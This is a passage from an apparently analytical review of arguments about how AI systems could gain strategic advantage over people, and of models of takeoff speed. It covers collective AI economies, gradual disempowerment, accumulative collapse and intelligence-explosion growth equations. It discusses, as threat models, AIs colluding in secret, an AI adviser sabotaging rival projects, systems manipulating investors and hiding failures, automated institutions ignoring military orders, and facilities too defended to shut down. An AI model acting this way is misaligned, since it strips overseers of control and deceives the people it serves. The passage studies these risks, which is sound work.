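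Robin Hanson defended the distributed view in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson describing the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with a single AI and very few resources by world standards finds one big innovation in AI software and quickly becomes far more capable. Hanson objects that innovations are rarely very large, rarely improve a wide range of abilities, and, when powerful, rarely stay secret within one project for long. The scenario needs an innovation with all three properties. His evidence comes from earlier technologies, none of which could do research, so it supports a low initial estimate of the probability of a single winner but cannot rule one out.

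### From trade with people to trade among AIs

An AI that depends on trade has reason to keep its partners, but Hall still expected a community of AIs to become dangerous because its members would think much faster than people. In his 2007 paper, he predicted that ten years after the first human-level AI, hardware of the same cost would run it a thousand times as fast. At that speed, an hour of human work would feel to the AI like about six weeks. Few AIs would wait that long for a person if another AI could do the same mental task in what felt like an hour.

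AIs could also share insights with one another much faster than with people. Hall suggested that their community might grow from 30,000 human equivalents to about 5 billion in a decade. The yearly growth factor is

(5,000,000,000 / 30,000)^(1/10) ≈ 3.3,

which means a doubling about every seven months. If growth were steady, the community would develop as follows.

| Years from the start | Human equivalents |
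|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 330,000 |
| 4 | 3.7 million |
| 6 | 41 million |
| 8 | 450 million |
| 10 | 5 billion |

Halfway through the decade, the community would do the work of only about 12 million people. It would gain half of its final size in the last seven months. Human equivalents measure work rather than the number of AIs, so 5 billion human equivalents could be 5 million AIs that each work a thousand times as fast as a person.

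Hall expected computing to become a thousand times cheaper in ten years, which would supply a factor of 1,000. More machines or more efficient software would have to supply the remaining factor of 167, which is growth of about 67% a year. These assumptions are ambitious, but they do not include a sudden jump or an AI that outgrows all the others.

AIs might still trade with people. In standard trade theory, a slow producer can still sell whatever it is least bad at, because that frees a fast producer for more valuable work. But a fast AI would have to wait for people to do their part, and the lost time could be worth more than the gain from the trade. Human wages could also fall below what people need to live on if running another AI became cheap enough. People could therefore keep selling to some AIs and still lose most of their influence.

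### What the AIs would still need from people

Manufacturing would hold back a community of fast AIs just as it would a speed explosion. Sotala notes that an AI might as well order manufactured goods from people. A reader of his post thought slow manufacturing and transport would at least rule out a takeoff within minutes or days, and that a takeoff might take several decades if progress depended heavily on physical experiments.

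Hall's figures show how much hardware a community of AIs would need. The example cluster in the discussion of hardware overhangs could run about 116,000 copies of a model. If each copy counted as one human equivalent, a community of 30,000 would need about a quarter of a cluster, and a community of 5 billion would need about 43,000 clusters. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the larger community would cost as much as 43 clusters do at the start. So how soon AIs could outgrow the human economy depends heavily on whether hardware keeps improving, and at first people would make that hardware.

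Robots might end this dependence. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* describes a future in which companies run entirely by AIs drive out those that rely on human decisions, and strong, precise robots do all the physical work. Growth would then depend on how quickly the machine economy could copy all its parts. 80,000 Hours suggests that copying them every few months, faster than Hall's seven months, could be a conservative estimate, since some complex living things copy themselves in days. Biology shows that fast copying is physically possible, but not how soon machines could do it, because an organism builds itself from chemicals in its surroundings, whereas a chip factory needs a huge network of specialised suppliers.

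Vinding also thinks that AIs would depend on tacit knowledge, skills that people use but cannot write down, such as how to turn the right knobs on an oil rig. An AI could not deduce most of this from general principles and would have to learn it by trial and error, alongside the people who have it.

Sotala replies that tacit knowledge is essentially pattern recognition, at which AI was quickly improving. His example is a system from the AI company DeepMind that made power use 15% more efficient in Google's data centres, which engineers had already heavily optimised. AI also would not have to learn every existing skill. Companies could add sensors to collect the data it lacks, or reorganise work so that the old skill no longer matters. Amazon arranges its warehouses in a way that makes little sense to people, and workers follow directions from software.

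The reply is convincing for large, standardised operations, where data are plentiful and mistakes do little harm. It is less convincing for rare repairs or building a new kind of factory, where there may be few examples to learn from. Tacit knowledge would probably delay independence from people much longer in some industries than in others, and AI systems would not be fully independent until the last essential industry could run without human help.

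prhodes, in *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, summarises how Hall's period of trade would end. The AIs would acquire the knowledge and resources to make one product after another, computers included, until they had nothing left to buy from people. Peaceful trade up to that point would require AIs that respect human property. A community that had become powerful enough, however, could change the laws that protect it.

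### Alliances, markets and copies

AI systems could act together against human interests in several ways that require very different amounts of planning. In a deliberate alliance, the AIs agree on a common aim, divide the work and keep the plan secret. Every additional member makes secrecy harder. If each of 100 AIs independently had a 1% chance of revealing the plan, the chance that none did would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

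AIs that trade without a plan don't need secrecy. Each AI in Hall's community chooses the faster supplier, so the human share of the economy shrinks. The AIs may have opposed goals and compete fiercely, as human companies do, but they need a way to make and enforce agreements.

Copies of one model can act together without a plan or trade, because they tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. If three independent reviewers each overlook a dangerous action 10% of the time, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.1%. If the reviewers are copies with the same blind spot, it could be 10%. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that people can easily mistake such a shared failure for genuine agreement, because every agent confidently reaches the same conclusion.

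The same similarity would make a deliberate alliance easier. If all 100 members of the secret alliance were copies that always made the same choice, the chance that it stayed secret could still be 99%. Experiments can test whether real agents coordinate this well.

Whether thousands of copies count as one AI or many depends on what one wants to predict. Sotala counts copies with the same goals as one. But a developer may rent out a million copies of a model to customers who want opposite things. These copies negotiate as separate AIs, since each pursues its own customer's interests, but they make similar mistakes, as if they were one system.

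Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster interviewed by Rodriguez, counts all copies of a model as one mind. He reasons that if one to five companies each run up to three leading AIs, with a million copies of each, about ten minds will decide almost everything. That is right if the values a model acquires in training outweigh its customers' instructions when the two conflict. One could test this condition by observing whether a copy working for one customer would betray that customer to help a copy working for another.

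Conflicting goals make an alliance harder, but they give people only limited protection. In *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman explains that strong agents usually trade with weak ones instead of robbing them because conquest takes a lot of resources, it destroys value, and the other person is often the most important resource. These reasons would still discourage AIs of similar strength from attacking one another, but they would discourage AIs from taking what people own only as long as human work was valuable or people could still defend themselves. Rivalry could also help people, because an AI that expected to lose from a plot would have a reason to expose it.

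### Later versions

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how markets alone could produce a catastrophe. "Multipolar" means that several powerful actors exist instead of one. In Critch's main story, competing firms sell software that can do a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another. They form a "production web" that covers materials, construction and utilities and needs nothing from companies outside it. People receive cheap goods and have no legal case against the companies. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, their facilities are too well defended to shut down, and the companies gradually use up resources that people need, such as drinking water.

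Critch then describes variants in which software replaces engineers before managers, or the banks automate instead of being left behind, but the ending is the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue whichever agent carries out each step. If one company refuses to automate, a competitor takes its place, so correcting or shutting down a single AI would not be enough to stop it.

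In a faster version, automated organisations make deals with almost every major company within 150 days. Early in the second year, three of the organisations start to cover the Earth with factories and agree to divide it into sectors to avoid fighting. Critch takes no position on how fast such events could really happen. The story shows that rivals could cooperate at humanity's expense without sharing a goal, but it is not evidence that they would.

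One objection is that a firm whose AIs do what its shareholders want could automate fully, join the web and produce as efficiently as any other firm, and it is unclear at what point it would start using its resources against those shareholders. The scenario works only if AIs have the wrong goals or serving people puts firms at a competitive disadvantage. If that disadvantage is tiny, aligned firms could keep up, and competition alone would not lead to disaster.

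*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), applies the collective argument to the AI agents that companies now deploy. It suggests that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has it alone. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent could have a second search for company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them, then combine the results. The researchers expect such networks partly because the most capable model costs too much for most tasks and a cheaper specialist is often good enough.

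They also based their case on the uneven skills of individual models, most of which could not then complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Leading models now often complete tasks that take a person a day or more, so a single model is now more likely to become general before any patchwork of models does. This weakens the cost argument less, because a company may still prefer cheap specialists when one model can do everything.

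Tomašev and colleagues add that agents have advantages over human organisations. They can exchange information very quickly, a coordinator can deal with every member directly, and copies of one base model are less likely to work at cross purposes. The network could still include people. If the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks, the network would count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, and it could depend on people's work without people being in charge.

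Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give a more optimistic version of the argument in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They think the idea of a single self-improving mind is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier intelligence explosions came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, which can already copy themselves, divide a task and recombine the results. As safeguards, they propose institutions in which AIs and people check one another, much as courts and governments do.

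Their evidence also includes research on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They found that these models simulate debates between different perspectives, and that the debates explain much of the models' advantage on hard problems. This supports the claim that good reasoning is social, but it weakens the case against a single dominant AI, because a model that can hold the debate internally can gain some of the benefits of a society without partners. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (Holme, 2026), a friendly critique, finds it hollow to argue that, because groups of people outperform individuals, socialising agents will become superintelligent.

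### The three assumptions

A collective takeoff would probably take years, because the community has to grow and become independent of human industry. Hall's example lasts a decade. Hanson also expects the next great change in economic growth to take roughly a decade, based on how long earlier ones took. He thinks ordinary testing of computer systems would reveal problems with AI goals in that time. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts the trend but asks what justifies extending it to AI. A few past transitions are too small a sample to support much confidence. Tomašev and colleagues allow that a collective takeoff could also start suddenly, if somebody introduces software much better at assigning tasks to existing agents.

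In Hall's and Critch's versions of the scenario, many AIs could gain the advantage without allying against people, provided that the AIs prefer trade to conflict. An alliance would make this outcome faster and more certain.

People could easily observe the early growth, since the AIs would have human suppliers and customers. It would be harder to tell when the community no longer needed these people. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for networks that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone, and for groups of agents whose close connections become permanent. They concede there may be no clear moment of arrival. Hall thought a change of ideas could spread through a worldwide AI community in minutes, too fast for human supervision. People who had watched its economic growth for years could therefore still miss the change that made it dangerous.

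## The argument that power could pass to AI systems gradually

In a gradual shift of power, people hand over one task after another to AI systems, each time for an ordinary reason, and eventually find that they cannot take the tasks back. This doesn't require AI systems to form an economy of their own.

### From lower costs to dependence

Sotala expects employers to automate a task once a machine that does it about as well as a person costs less to buy and maintain than the person costs to employ. Narrow AI limits these savings because developers have to modify or even redesign it for each new task. Each round of automation leaves people with the work that requires adaptability. That work then makes up a growing share of the economy, so the reward for building AI general enough to do it keeps rising.

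Competition spreads automation through an industry. Suppose every company makes a product for $95 and sells it for $100. One company automates and cuts its costs by 10%, to $85.50. It can lower its price to $94 and still earn $8.50 per unit, up from $5, while any competitor that matches the price loses $1 per unit. The competitors may think automation is reckless, but they have to automate too or leave the market.

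The risk of an expensive malfunction makes companies slower to hand control to AI systems, especially established companies with a lot to lose. Sotala argues that startups have less to lose and could use autonomous AI to overtake them. Some large investors also accept the risk. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault, and Sotala takes such cases as a sign that companies will trust software with huge sums if the expected profit is high enough. In the 2018 chapter, Sotala also cites a legal argument that a person could register an American limited liability company, bind it to follow an AI's decisions, and then withdraw from it. Somebody who set up several such companies would risk only the companies' starting capital.

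Humans then supervise the system's actions instead of approving them. Military planners distinguish a person "in the loop", who must give the order before a robot uses lethal force, from a person "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. Sotala reports that the US military wanted to move from the first arrangement to the second, and that the operators of some missile defences already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. One reason for the move is that an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its pilot.

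The same can happen in an office without any change of policy. A supervisor who approves 40 decisions in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If an AI system raises the number to 4,000, the supervisor has about seven seconds. The supervisor still signs every decision but can no longer examine the reasons behind it.

In the last step of Sotala's sketch of a gradual takeover, people come to depend on AI systems. They carry on despite the risk partly for profit and partly because they have built a great deal around the systems. Suppose an insurer saves $2 million a year by automating its claims department. In the first year, it could rehire its old staff for $1 million. Ten years later, the staff have retired, nobody trains replacements, and the insurer's partners expect an answer within seconds, so going back might cost $50 million. By then, a risk that would have justified stopping in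 the first year may no longer be enough. The argument therefore holds only if the cost of going back rises faster than the evidence of harm.

### An adviser that nobody contradicts

People can also lose control without giving an AI any formal authority. Sotala describes a system that only makes recommendations. Its users may lack the time, knowledge or confidence to check them, and once it has a good reputation, acting on its advice becomes routine. Officials already follow procedures strictly to avoid blame for mistakes, and following an AI's advice would protect them even better. If the advice has never been wrong, an employee who rejects it risks their job.

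Deferring to such a system can be perfectly sensible. Suppose an AI gets 99% of yes-or-no decisions right, a manager gets 95% right, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the AI is

(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 84%.

A manager who overruled the AI every time they disagreed would be wrong about five times out of six. After a few such mistakes, most managers would stop overruling it. But they would then also accept advice that served some goal of the AI's own, because they would assume that the AI had again detected something people had missed.

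Sotala mentions robots that locate snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers always trust the robot, they are effectively following its orders, and giving it a gun would only remove a formality. In another of Sotala's scenarios, an AI gains a decisive advantage while officially remaining an adviser to Google. The company follows the AI's strategic advice and grows steadily more powerful until nobody can stop it. The AI also writes code that people find hard to understand and that sabotages competing AI projects.

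### Pursuing what can be measured

The first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) explains how things could go wrong even without an AI that has plans of its own, like the one in the Google scenario. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that somebody can measure quickly. For example, an AI can learn to persuade people to vote for a candidate by trying many messages and counting which ones work, but it can't learn this way to help them decide whether they should, because no quick measurement shows whether it succeeded.

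Institutions would therefore give AI systems goals that substitute for what people really want. A police force, for example, might aim for fewer complaints and a stronger public sense of security. At first, preventing crime would be the best way to achieve both, but a more capable system might find that hiding failures and discouraging complaints works better. Investors might own increasingly valuable shares, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing their money was having the effects they wanted.

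For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Christiano thinks this job would eventually become too complex for human reasoning. People would then have to give it to AI systems, which would again learn it by trial and error, with success judged by something measurable. Human intentions would have less and less influence on where society was heading, although many people would be getting richer.

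Christiano presents this as a consequence of failing to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. If developers solved it, an AI could ask what a measure was for and would not exploit the measure's flaws. The scenario is therefore much less plausible if intent alignment turns out to be easy. Competition between institutions would remain a problem, however, because an AI that faithfully serves a company's managers does not necessarily serve the public.

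### Why institutions serve people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed the institutional side of the argument in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on their paper, quotes its central claim that even incremental progress in AI, with no coordinated attempt to seize power, creates a substantial risk that people will lose their influence. This would happen because machines would outcompete people in almost every role, including work, decision making, art and companionship.

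People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because institutions cannot function without them. A company needs employees, who can leave or strike. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. Even a ruler who cares nothing for the population has reason to keep it healthy and educated if its work pays for the army. AI that can replace people would remove this reason, even if no rights were abolished.

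Falling demand for human work would lower wages and reduce people's power as employees and customers. Companies would respond more to whoever still had money, which might be other companies and their AI systems. People would also lose their part in economic decisions as managers and investors delegated them to AI systems.

As the state came to rely less on taxing wages, it would have less financial reason to protect them. If a government gets 60% of its revenue from wages, bad policies that halve wages cost it 30% of its revenue. If wages supply only 10% and taxes on automated companies supply most of the rest, the same policies cost it 5%. Automated offices and security forces would also reduce its need for citizens' cooperation. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes the end point as an effective state, run by AI, that has lost the mechanisms of democratic participation.

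Culture has also depended on people to create ideas, choose among them and pass them on. An idea that badly harms everyone who holds it has usually had trouble spreading. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and also keep them company, harmful ideas could spread because they hold people's attention or suit the companies that run the systems.

These three changes reinforce one another because each institution has helped to correct the others. Voters could demand new laws when employers mistreated workers, and workers could strike and journalists could expose the abuse when governments mistreated citizens. People whose labour has lost its economic value have less money to support campaigns or independent media, and can exert less pressure by threatening to strike. Automated companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation,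 which weakens people's position further.

Retired people are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes, which shows that voting can protect a group whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and soldiers and officials are still human, so the example doesn't show whether voting would protect everyone if hardly anyone's work mattered. Broad ownership of AI companies might also help, as long as the state kept enforcing the owners' rights.

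### Visible steps and an invisible loss

These steps don't require a sudden jump in AI abilities, because a slightly better system is enough to justify the next handover. They don't require a plot either, since every company can decide by looking at its own costs. Nor do they require a hostile system that someone could find and switch off. If one product misbehaved, its customers would probably replace it with another and continue to depend on AI.

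The process could still be fairly fast. According to the commentary on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, "gradual" is relative to the standard story of a sudden takeover and need not mean many years. Ordinary commercial adoption sets the pace, and adoption could speed up if each new system were easier to install than the last.

A gradual transfer of power to AI systems could happen in full public view. A ministry might automate a tenth of its work each year and publish the figure. Perhaps in the sixth year, the last officials who could run the ministry without the software would leave. The annual figures would not show this change, because they measure how much work the software does, not whether people could take it back. To find that out, the ministry would have to switch the software off for a while, which would be expensive and disruptive.

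The usual signs of trouble might also be missing. *What failure looks like* suggests that there may be no definite moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong. Many would feel uneasy, and some would demand reform. But educated observers would disagree in good faith, because the forces taking control away from people would resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. Statistics might not settle the dispute either, since AI systems would be pursuing measurable goals, including the appearance of prosperity.

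### Harms that build up to a collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a gradual route with a much more visible ending. It contrasts the "decisive" catastrophe usually discussed, caused by one superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

The paper's main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated content has ruined public debate, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure. None of these harms threatens civilisation on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents a common response, and regional conflicts grow into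 larger wars.

A simple model shows how the build-up and the trigger work together. Let D be the accumulated damage, on a scale where 100 means collapse. Let s be the new damage each year, and r the share of existing damage that society repairs each year. Then

D(next year) = (1 − r) × D(this year) + s.

Damage eventually levels off at s / r. With invented values of 4 points for s and 20% for r, it levels off at 20 points. A shock of 30 points would then raise it to 50, and society would recover. If AI has also weakened the courts, the press and public services, so that r is only 5%, damage starting from zero rises towards 80 points and passes 70 after about 41 years. From then on, the same shock would cause a collapse.

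One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast a disruption can spread, but it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years.

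Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that might work better than ever while no longer serving people, whereas Kasirzadeh describes institutions breaking down. Blackouts and market crashes would be easy to see, but it would be hard to recognise that separate problems were making one another worse. Kasirzadeh therefore proposes that regulators in different sectors share data about how risks combine, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

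### Whether people would resist

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both accounts describe a society sliding towards disaster with little opposition. They include feedback that reinforces the harm but leave out feedback that would slow it. Adding the missing feedback to the model above would make r rise with the damage, because people who lose their jobs or rights organise, strike and vote for restrictions. If r rose back to 20%, the damage would fall back towards 20.

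Jedlička supports this with history. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects the outcome to differ between regions, because the European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy. A single worldwide loss of control therefore looks less likely.

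Jedlička imagines a split over AI, with a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or investments depend on the technology, facing a resistance movement of people who have lost work or independence. Emotions could strengthen either side, since some people would become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others would resent systems that seemed to limit their freedom.

The criticism fairly describes the two accounts' emphasis but overstates what they omit. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions citizens who resist surveillance, although governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolution, as Jedlička acknowledges, and expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it. So the disagreement is mainly about whether resistance would succeed. The historical examples don't settle this. They show that people resist disruptive machines, but Jedlička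 concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

The main reply is that competition may punish those who resist. A company that refuses to automate loses customers, and *What failure looks like* predicts that states which slow down will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One restricts AI and grows by 3% a year, while the other grows by 8%. After 20 years, the second economy is

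(1.08 / 1.03)²⁰ ≈ 2.6

times as large as the first. The regional differences that Jedlička describes make this problem worse, because they give every cautious country a less cautious rival.

But restrictions put a country at a competitive disadvantage only in proportion to what they cost, and a rule that kept trained people able to take over essential services from AI might cost very little. A country can also remain independent with a smaller economy than its rival's. If the leading powers adopted the same restrictions, none of them would fall behind the others, although Jedlička doubts they will agree on a common approach.

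Timing may matter more than the strength of public feeling. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and voters have more influence over a government that needs their taxes and labour. People are therefore best able to resist early, before AI replaces their labour, but that is also when the harm is least obvious. Jedlička describes how they might still act in time, in a "social singularity". This is a break in social development that occurs because people expect transformative AI and react by redirecting or stopping it before it arrives. Jedlička does not claim that this will happen, and accepts that events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time before sudden unrest, or that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

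### Whether AI would have gained an advantage

Bostrom and Sotala both define strategic advantage by what an AI can do, so an AI could have it without seeking it. Sotala writes that an AI could gain a decisive advantage if people voluntarily gave it enough power, and that several AIs without enough power for a decisive advantage could still have a major one. Because an AI's capabilities are separate from its values, it could hold an advantage for years without using it. Sotala's chapter does not cover accidental harm by an AI that is trying to cooperate.

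The definitions do require somebody to hold the advantage. The AI adviser that nobody contradicts clearly qualifies, because one system decides what a powerful organisation does. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, power might be spread over countless systems that serve different companies and agencies. People would have lost control, but no AI would necessarily be able to direct them all. Kasirzadeh's collapse fits the definitions least well, since it could destroy the power supplies and data centres that AI systems need. A reasonable test is whether any AI, or group of AIs able to act together, could defeat people's attempt to take back control. Losses of control that fail this test may be just as bad for humanity, but they are not cases of AI gaining a strategic advantage.

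Such losses could still make it easier for an AI to gain one later. Sotala lists conditions that make an attack on people more attractive to an AI, and two of them are likely results of a gradual shift: extensive automation, which reduces the AI's need for human workers, and control of an organisation that people cannot attack without enormous damage to themselves. Shulman's model of when a rational AI would attack shows the effect of the second. With success worth 100 to the AI, cooperation 60 and failure 0, it needed better than a 60% chance of winning. If control of such an organisation protected it from retaliation and raised the value of failure to 40, the threshold would fall to

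(60 − 40) / (100 − 40) ≈ 33%.

The second part of *What failure looks like* describes how people might discover that they have lost control. Military leaders issue an order and find that the automated institutions beneath them ignore it. They try to respond, but their response has to pass through the same kind of institutions.

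## Mathematical models of how fast a takeoff could be

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't include a timetable. To work one out, researchers have adapted a 1995 model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones developed to explain long-run economic growth.

### The growth equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured for example by how much research an AI can do per unit of computing. Let E be the research effort that goes into improving the software. In the standard model, software improves each year by the proportion

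g = c × E^λ / A^β,

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well research effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they are only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers progress half as fast once the software is twice as good.

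As long as people do all the research, each improvement in software makes further progress harder but adds no researchers, so keeping a steady pace requires more and more people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this has happened in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Writing E = kA, where k is another constant, gives

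g = c × k^λ × A^(λ − β).

Every improvement now adds researchers, which speeds up progress, and uses up easy ideas, which slows it down. The usual measure of which effect is stronger is the returns parameter r = λ / β, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, the extra researchers matter more and growth accelerates. Growth continues at a constant rate if r is exactly 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

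Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of software takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
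| All ten doublings | 70 months | 120 months | 242 months |

Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times better in every column, but they take more than three times as long at r = 0.8 as at r = 1.2. Even at r = 0.8, growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. If β were 0.5 and λ 0.6, r would still be 1.2, but ten doublings would take about 90 months instead of 70.

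### Delays and the three feedback loops

At r = 1.2, the doubling times in the example shrink so quickly that an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about 93 months. Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and gives one reason it would not in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to design, train and deploy its successor before that successor can do research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it has a minimum, however short, software cannot become infinitely good by a particular date, just as the fixed manufacturing delay kept the speed explosion finite.

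*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves a similar result for a growth equation in which software helps research only after a fixed deployment delay. Growth then stays finite at every date, whatever the value of r, but it can still be enormous. If r is above 1, the exponent of the software level eventually grows by a factor of about r with every delay. For example, with a six-month delay and an r of 1.2, software that is already 10¹⁰ times better than its starting level would be about 10¹² times better than that starting level six months later.

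Ord considers it plausible that growth is steady while people do the research, then speeds up as AI shortens the generation time. Once the generation time can shrink no further, growth would stay fast but steady, then level off as the software approaches some limit. For strategic advantage, the height of that limit and the speed of the fast phase matter much more than whether the curve reaches infinity in finite time.

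Different kinds of improvement have very different generation times. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. Its figures are rough guesses and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
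|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and the equipment that makes chips | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | The number of factories and chips | Years to build a factory | 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

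In Sotala's list, the software loop is the intelligence explosion, and the chip technology loop corresponds to the speed explosion because it produces better hardware. The chip production loop has no exact counterpart because it increases the quantity of hardware. It differs from a hardware overhang, in which the machines already exist. A speed explosion would need this loop too if each new design required new factories.

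The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. Robots that can build factories and more robots should roughly double their output whenever their number doubles, unless raw materials run short. In chip technology, each past doubling of research spending produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, although part of that spending went to equipment rather than researchers. The evidence puts software much closer to the threshold for acceleration. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% if the software and chip technology loops operate together, and at 90% if all three do.

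An explosion could still happen if the software loop failed, but it would look different. In Forethought's gradual scenario, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only once AI and robots have automated the chip industry. In the "bumpy" scenario, software improves about a thousandfold, then stalls until hardware catches up. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI then shortens the delays in the other two loops.

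The loops also affect how many actors would share the advantage. A software explosion would be the fastest kind and the most likely to favour a single system, because it could give all the power to whoever had the most chips and the best algorithms, possibly a single company. An explosion that included chip production would need mines, power stations and factories in many countries, whose owners could all demand something in return.

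An older model by Davidson, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, combines software, hardware and rising investment. It estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson guessed that this transition would require 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If people did all the research, effective compute would grow about threefold a year, and the transition would take about eight years. With AI doing a growing share of the research, the model gave five years using his best-guess inputs.

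Davidson then ran the model many times with different inputs. The median takeoff time was about three years, but a tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years and another tenth more than 12.5. This is one of the few estimates that roughly match how the five scenarios define the speed assumption, because it starts with a visible change and ends with AI that Davidson thinks could very likely disempower humanity for good if it wanted to. But the model leaves out the delay between developing an AI and deploying it, so the real transition could be slower.

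### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past progress. If software has improved at a steady rate, A^β must have grown as fast as E^λ, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

The newest estimate comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The efficiency of AI on a fixed set of tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI laboratories about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these two factors give

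r = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates, which come from several areas of computing.

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of AI on fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, with adjustments for other kinds of progress | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
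| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. The data are therefore some evidence of acceleration, but they do not establish it.

Chan and colleagues calculate what values in the upper part of the table would imply. They average estimates from three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Under these assumptions, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast, so a year of progress at the old pace would take about five weeks.

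The λ of 1.40 is suspicious. It implies that twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas most growth models assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. A likely explanation is that computing power grew alongside the research workforce and caused some of the progress that the estimate attributes to researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that this could also make r look too high. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17. If r were also lower, the acceleration might not happen at all.

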